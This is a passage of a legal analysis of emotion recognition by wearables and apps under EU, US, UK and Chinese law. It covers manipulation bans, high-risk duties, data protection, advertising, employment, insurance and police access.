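The ban on emotion recognition in Article 5(1)(f) does not protect customers, because its purpose is to correct the imbalance of power at work and in education. The Commission says that a call centre may track callers' anger, and that a supermarket may use cameras to look for suspicious customers if it does not track its employees and has sufficient safeguards. It also says the ban does not cover emotion recognition used to personalise adverts.

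Such adverts could still breach Article 5(1)(a), the ban on harmful manipulation. Leaving aside the requirement that a company sells or uses an AI system, three conditions must all hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These materially distort someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
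- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The snack advert timed to a bad evening comes close to meeting the first condition. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as typically exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people more susceptible. The company need not intend the manipulation, because the ban also covers systems that learn such techniques on their own. A closed-loop system that learns to advertise snacks to people when they are sad could therefore qualify, unless the behaviour is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions.

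The second condition is harder to prove for an individual. In the advertising example, stress raised the chance of a purchase from 1.0% to 1.5%, so a third of the stressed buyers would not otherwise have bought, but nobody can identify which ones. This is less of an obstacle under the Commission's approach, because a plausible causal link is enough and authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group.

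The snack advert would most likely not meet the third condition, significant harm. The Commission judges harm by its severity, its cumulative effects, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how long it lasts or whether it can be reversed. One unwanted packet of crisps is not significant harm. A betting app very probably causes significant harm if it sends offers whenever a gambling addict's watch suggests low mood, until the addict has lost the rent money. The case of a person with an eating disorder who receives the snack advert every bad evening for a year is less clear. The cumulative effect could be serious, but the Commission gives no figure or test to settle it.

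Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances, but only where significant harm is likely. The list does not include a passing low mood. Depression might count as a disability, and targeting 14-year-olds who feel worthless, which Facebook seemed to offer in a leaked document, would involve age.

Consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act. Under the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice can be unfair without causing significant harm if it is likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise take. The directive treats knowingly exploiting a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement as a possible sign of an aggressive practice. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive gives the example of a trader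 who identifies that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotion-based adverts accordingly. A regulator acting against mood-timed adverts would therefore do better to start with the directive than with the AI Act.

### High-risk systems and the duty to inform

Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban is "high-risk", which means that providers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and allow human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that monitors its user's mood, even if only the user sees the results. Other examples include cameras that look for aggression in a concert audience and software that gauges callers' emotions at a call centre. Systems that detect drowsy drivers are outside this class.

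These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. It left alone the dates that matter most in the meantime:

| Rule | Applies from | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, exploitation and emotion recognition at work or in education | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
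| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No |

The Omnibus includes a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026, but it applied only to the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, not to the duty to inform.

An exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. The high-risk rules will apply to a system on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a mood-reading watch in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting those rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Because the exemption refers to the whole regulation, a company might argue that it also exempts older systems from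 the duty to inform.

Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the notice must reach everyone, including children, no later than their first exposure, and that the duty also applies when software analyses recordings afterwards. A pop-up before a game starts would be enough. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, which gives a wearable that infers mood as an example.

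Article 50(3) does not require a company to say why it is reading emotions, although data protection law does. It also does not require a reminder when an estimate of someone's emotions triggers an advert, so the only notice a person gets may be a message on the day they unpack the watch. The Commission stresses that giving notice does not make a use of emotion recognition lawful.

If a watch processes all its data on the device, it isn't clear who would have to give the notice. The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation using the system under its authority, and the Act excludes people using AI for personal purposes. A maker that runs the software on its own servers is arguably the deployer, but if the software runs only on the device for its owner, there may be no deployer. That is harmless when only the owner sees the emotion estimate, but less so when an app on the owner's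 phone uses it to choose adverts.

### Data protection and the status of a stress score

Since 2018, the GDPR has covered all personal data, including the moods users type in, which the AI Act's ban leaves out. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing health data, or biometric data used to identify people, unless an exception applies. For a consumer app, that exception is usually explicit consent.

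A wristband that only estimates mood does not use the pulse to identify anyone, so whether Article 9 of the GDPR covers its output depends on whether that output is health data. The GDPR defines health data as data about physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status. "Possible depression" clearly fits this definition, and "excited" probably does not. A stress score is a borderline case, but a long record of stress scores and resting heart rates would be hard to exclude. The Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly. In 2022 it held that the article also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. In its 2023 judgment on Meta and the German competition authority, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a company cannot avoid Article 9 by arguing that its estimates are inaccurate.

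Consent must be free, and under recital 43 of the GDPR it is unlikely to be where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers consent at work problematic for that reason. The Dutch authority applied the same reasoning to wearables in 2016, when it investigated two companies that had given staff wristbands and could see how much staff moved and, in one case, how they slept. It concluded that employers may not process such health data even with employees' permission, and both companies stopped.

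The best-known decision on emotion recognition is the Hungarian authority's 2022 case against Budapest Bank. The bank used software to analyse recorded customer service calls for emotion, partly to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The authority fined it 250 million forints (roughly €650,000). The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the authority also ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in calls and required a separate balancing of interests for employees, because of their subordinate position. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and did not rely on Article 9's special protection for biometric data, which suggests that regulators can act against emotion recognition even where Article 9 does not apply.

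Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act of 2022 forbids online platforms to show adverts based on profiling with the GDPR's sensitive categories of data, even with the user's consent. Article 28(2) forbids platforms to show minors adverts based on profiling with the minors' personal data. If a stress score is health data, a social network may not use it to pick adverts for anyone; otherwise, the network may use it for adults who have agreed.

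These limits apply only to online platforms, which publish their users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces. The smallest companies are exempt. The snack company's own app is not a platform, so the Digital Services Act's limits on adverts would not apply to it, but it would still need consent under the GDPR and have to comply with consumer law.

### Health data in the United States

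The United States has no general federal privacy law. HIPAA, the medical privacy law, does not usually cover data from consumer wearables, but it protects readings collected by a wellness programme that an employer runs as part of its group health plan.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has filled part of the gap. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices, and most of the agency's health app cases concern broken promises. In 2021 it settled with Flo, a period-tracking app that had promised to keep users' data private but passed it to Facebook and Google. In 2023 the prescription discount service GoodRx paid $1.5 million, and the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after disclosing customers' email addresses and health questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies. The FTC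 barred GoodRx and BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising.

The FTC's case against BetterHelp is the closest precedent for the sale of emotional data, since people had told the company about their mental health before it used their data to find more customers. The FTC could take the same approach to a wearable maker that promised to keep mood data private and then sold it. If the maker disclosed the sale in its privacy policy, the case would be harder, because the FTC would have to prove unfairness. That requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A small harm to very many people can count as substantial, so the FTC might be able to act against mood-timed adverts, but no case has tested this.

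The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule. Since July 2024 the rule has explicitly covered health apps and fitness trackers, and explicitly counted sharing data without the user's authorisation as a breach. After such a breach, the company must notify the people affected.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, goes much further. Its definition of consumer health data includes vital signs, bodily functions and health information that algorithms infer from other data. Companies need consent to collect anything beyond what the requested service requires, a separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Consumers can sue, which they cannot do under the FTC Act. The law's main gap is that its definition of a consumer excludes people acting as employees, so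 it would protect the office worker against the sleep app but not against the employer.

### Do biometric and neural-data laws reach the wrist?

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. It does not cover pulse, sweat or temperature, so it does not apply to an ordinary wristband, although it may apply to one whose microphone extracts a voiceprint. The law also accepts a written release that an employee signs as a condition of employment, a kind of consent that European regulators reject.

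By the end of 2025 four states had passed laws on neural data, and whether these cover wrist signals depends on a few words in each:

| State | What the law covers | Skin conductance from a wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, if used or meant for identification | Probably not, unless the company uses it to identify people |
| California (2024) | Activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, unless inferred from non-neural information | Arguable |
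| Montana (2025) | Similar, but excludes downstream physical effects such as breathing rate and pupil dilation | Probably not |
| Connecticut (2025) | Activity of the central nervous system only | No |

In California, a lawyer for the wearer could argue that a skin conductance sensor measures nervous system activity, because the sympathetic nerves that make the hands sweat are part of the peripheral nervous system. The company could answer that the sensor measures sweat, from which nerve activity is inferred. The company's reading seems more natural, and its argument is stronger still for a pulse sensor, which measures blood. Its defence is weaker for a wristband that picks up the electrical signals controlling the hand's muscles.

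California's general privacy law may protect the wearer anyway. It treats health information as sensitive, gives people the right to limit some uses of it, and has covered employees since 2023. But people generally have to object after the fact, while Washington State requires their agreement beforehand.

### American workplaces

No federal law bans employers from estimating emotions. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 covers devices used to judge whether someone is honest, including voice stress analysers. It would stop most private employers from using a wristband as a lie detector, but not from using one to monitor stress.

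The Americans with Disabilities Act is more useful because it bars employers from requiring a medical examination unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In December 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published a fact sheet warning that wearables which collect heart rate or other physical data may amount to such an examination. It took the fact sheet down early in 2025, after the change of administration, but the statute has not changed. An employer that requires staff to wear a stress wristband is therefore taking a legal risk, which is much smaller if wearing it is voluntary.

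Discounts make it harder to tell whether participation is voluntary. The federal agency once allowed rewards of up to 30% of the cost of an employee's health insurance, but a court found that it had not justified this figure, and the rule lapsed in 2019 without a replacement. The $200 offered to the office worker's colleague would probably be legal, but the upper limit is unclear.

State legislators have tried to go further. In 2025 California legislators considered AB 1221, a bill to ban workplace surveillance tools that use emotion recognition, but did not pass it that year. They did pass SB 7, on automated decisions about workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Vermont's H.262, introduced the same year, would also restrict emotion recognition by employers. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 bans systems intended to manipulate people, but only into harming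 themselves or others or committing crimes. That ban is far narrower than the EU's and would not apply to advertising.

### Britain and China

Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act. In 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against emotion analysis technologies and said it had yet to see one that met data protection requirements. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, partly because the company had not offered them a clear alternative. The same objection would apply to a stress-monitoring wristband that employees had no real choice to refuse.

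China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats biometric and health data as sensitive, and a company that relies on consent to process such data must obtain separate consent for it. But employers may process data without consent where this is necessary to manage staff under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. The Beijing bus company could have tried to rely on this exception. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would require providers of human-like AI companions to assess users' emotions and step in when these become extreme. The resulting records would need protection of their own.

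### Insurers and the police

The AI Act also classifies systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, with duties that apply from December 2027. Until then, the GDPR is the main limit. In most cases an insurer needs explicit consent to use health data, and a regulator could question whether that consent is freely given if refusing makes a policy much more expensive. An insurer that uses stress scores from an unrelated app to raise someone's premium might also breach the AI Act's ban on social scoring, which covers unfavourable treatment based on data from unrelated social contexts.

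In the United States, health insurers selling to individuals and small employers may not vary premiums by health status, so they cannot charge someone more because of a stress score. Life insurers may take health into account, subject to state rules against unfair discrimination.

A 2016 directive on law enforcement allows EU police to process health data only where strictly necessary. Since 18 August 2026 they have been able to send orders for electronic evidence directly to service providers in other member states, though orders for the most sensitive data need a judge's approval. The duty to tell people about emotion recognition does not apply where the law permits police to use it to detect, prevent or investigate crime, subject to safeguards. From December 2027, EU law will classify AI that police use as a polygraph or similar tool as high-risk, which means it is regulated but not forbidden.

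American police usually need a warrant to see data stored with a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required one for a week or more of phone location records, despite an older doctrine that people lose protection for what they share with a business. The Court has not decided whether police also need a warrant for months of heart rate data, which are at least as revealing. The law is even less settled when police buy the data from a broker. A federal bill to require a warrant for such purchases passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but not the Senate, and Montana became the first state to restrict them in 2025.

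### One wristband, six uses

The table shows how these rules, as of December 2026, apply to a wristband that estimates stress or mood from pulse, skin conductance and temperature. In the driver's case, the wristband estimates only fatigue.

| Use | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Stress alerts to a manager | Banned since February 2025, even with consent. Narrow exception where stress creates a specific danger. | No federal ban. Disability law limits compulsory use. Washington's health data law does not protect employees. |
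| Fatigue alerts to a driver | Outside the AI Act's emotion rules. The GDPR still applies if the employer receives the data. | Generally legal. If compulsory, it may have to meet the test of business necessity. |
| Adverts timed by mood | Not banned as such. Illegal if significant harm is likely, and possibly under consumer law without it. Notice required. Online platforms may not use health data, even with consent. | Generally legal if the company keeps its promises. The FTC can act on deception or substantial injury. Washington requires consent. |
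| Insurance discount | Legal with valid explicit consent, which is doubtful if refusal is costly. High-risk duties from December 2027. | Legal for life insurance, within state rules. Health insurers for individuals and small employers may not price by health status. Limits on workplace rewards are unclear. |
| Shop sensing customers | Not covered by the workplace ban if the shop leaves out its staff. Notice required, and a legal basis under the GDPR. | No federal ban. Washington requires consent. Illinois's biometric law does not cover pulse or sweat. |
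| Police access | Allowed where strictly necessary and authorised by law. The duty to inform may not apply. | Usually by warrant. Purchase from brokers is unsettled outside Montana. |
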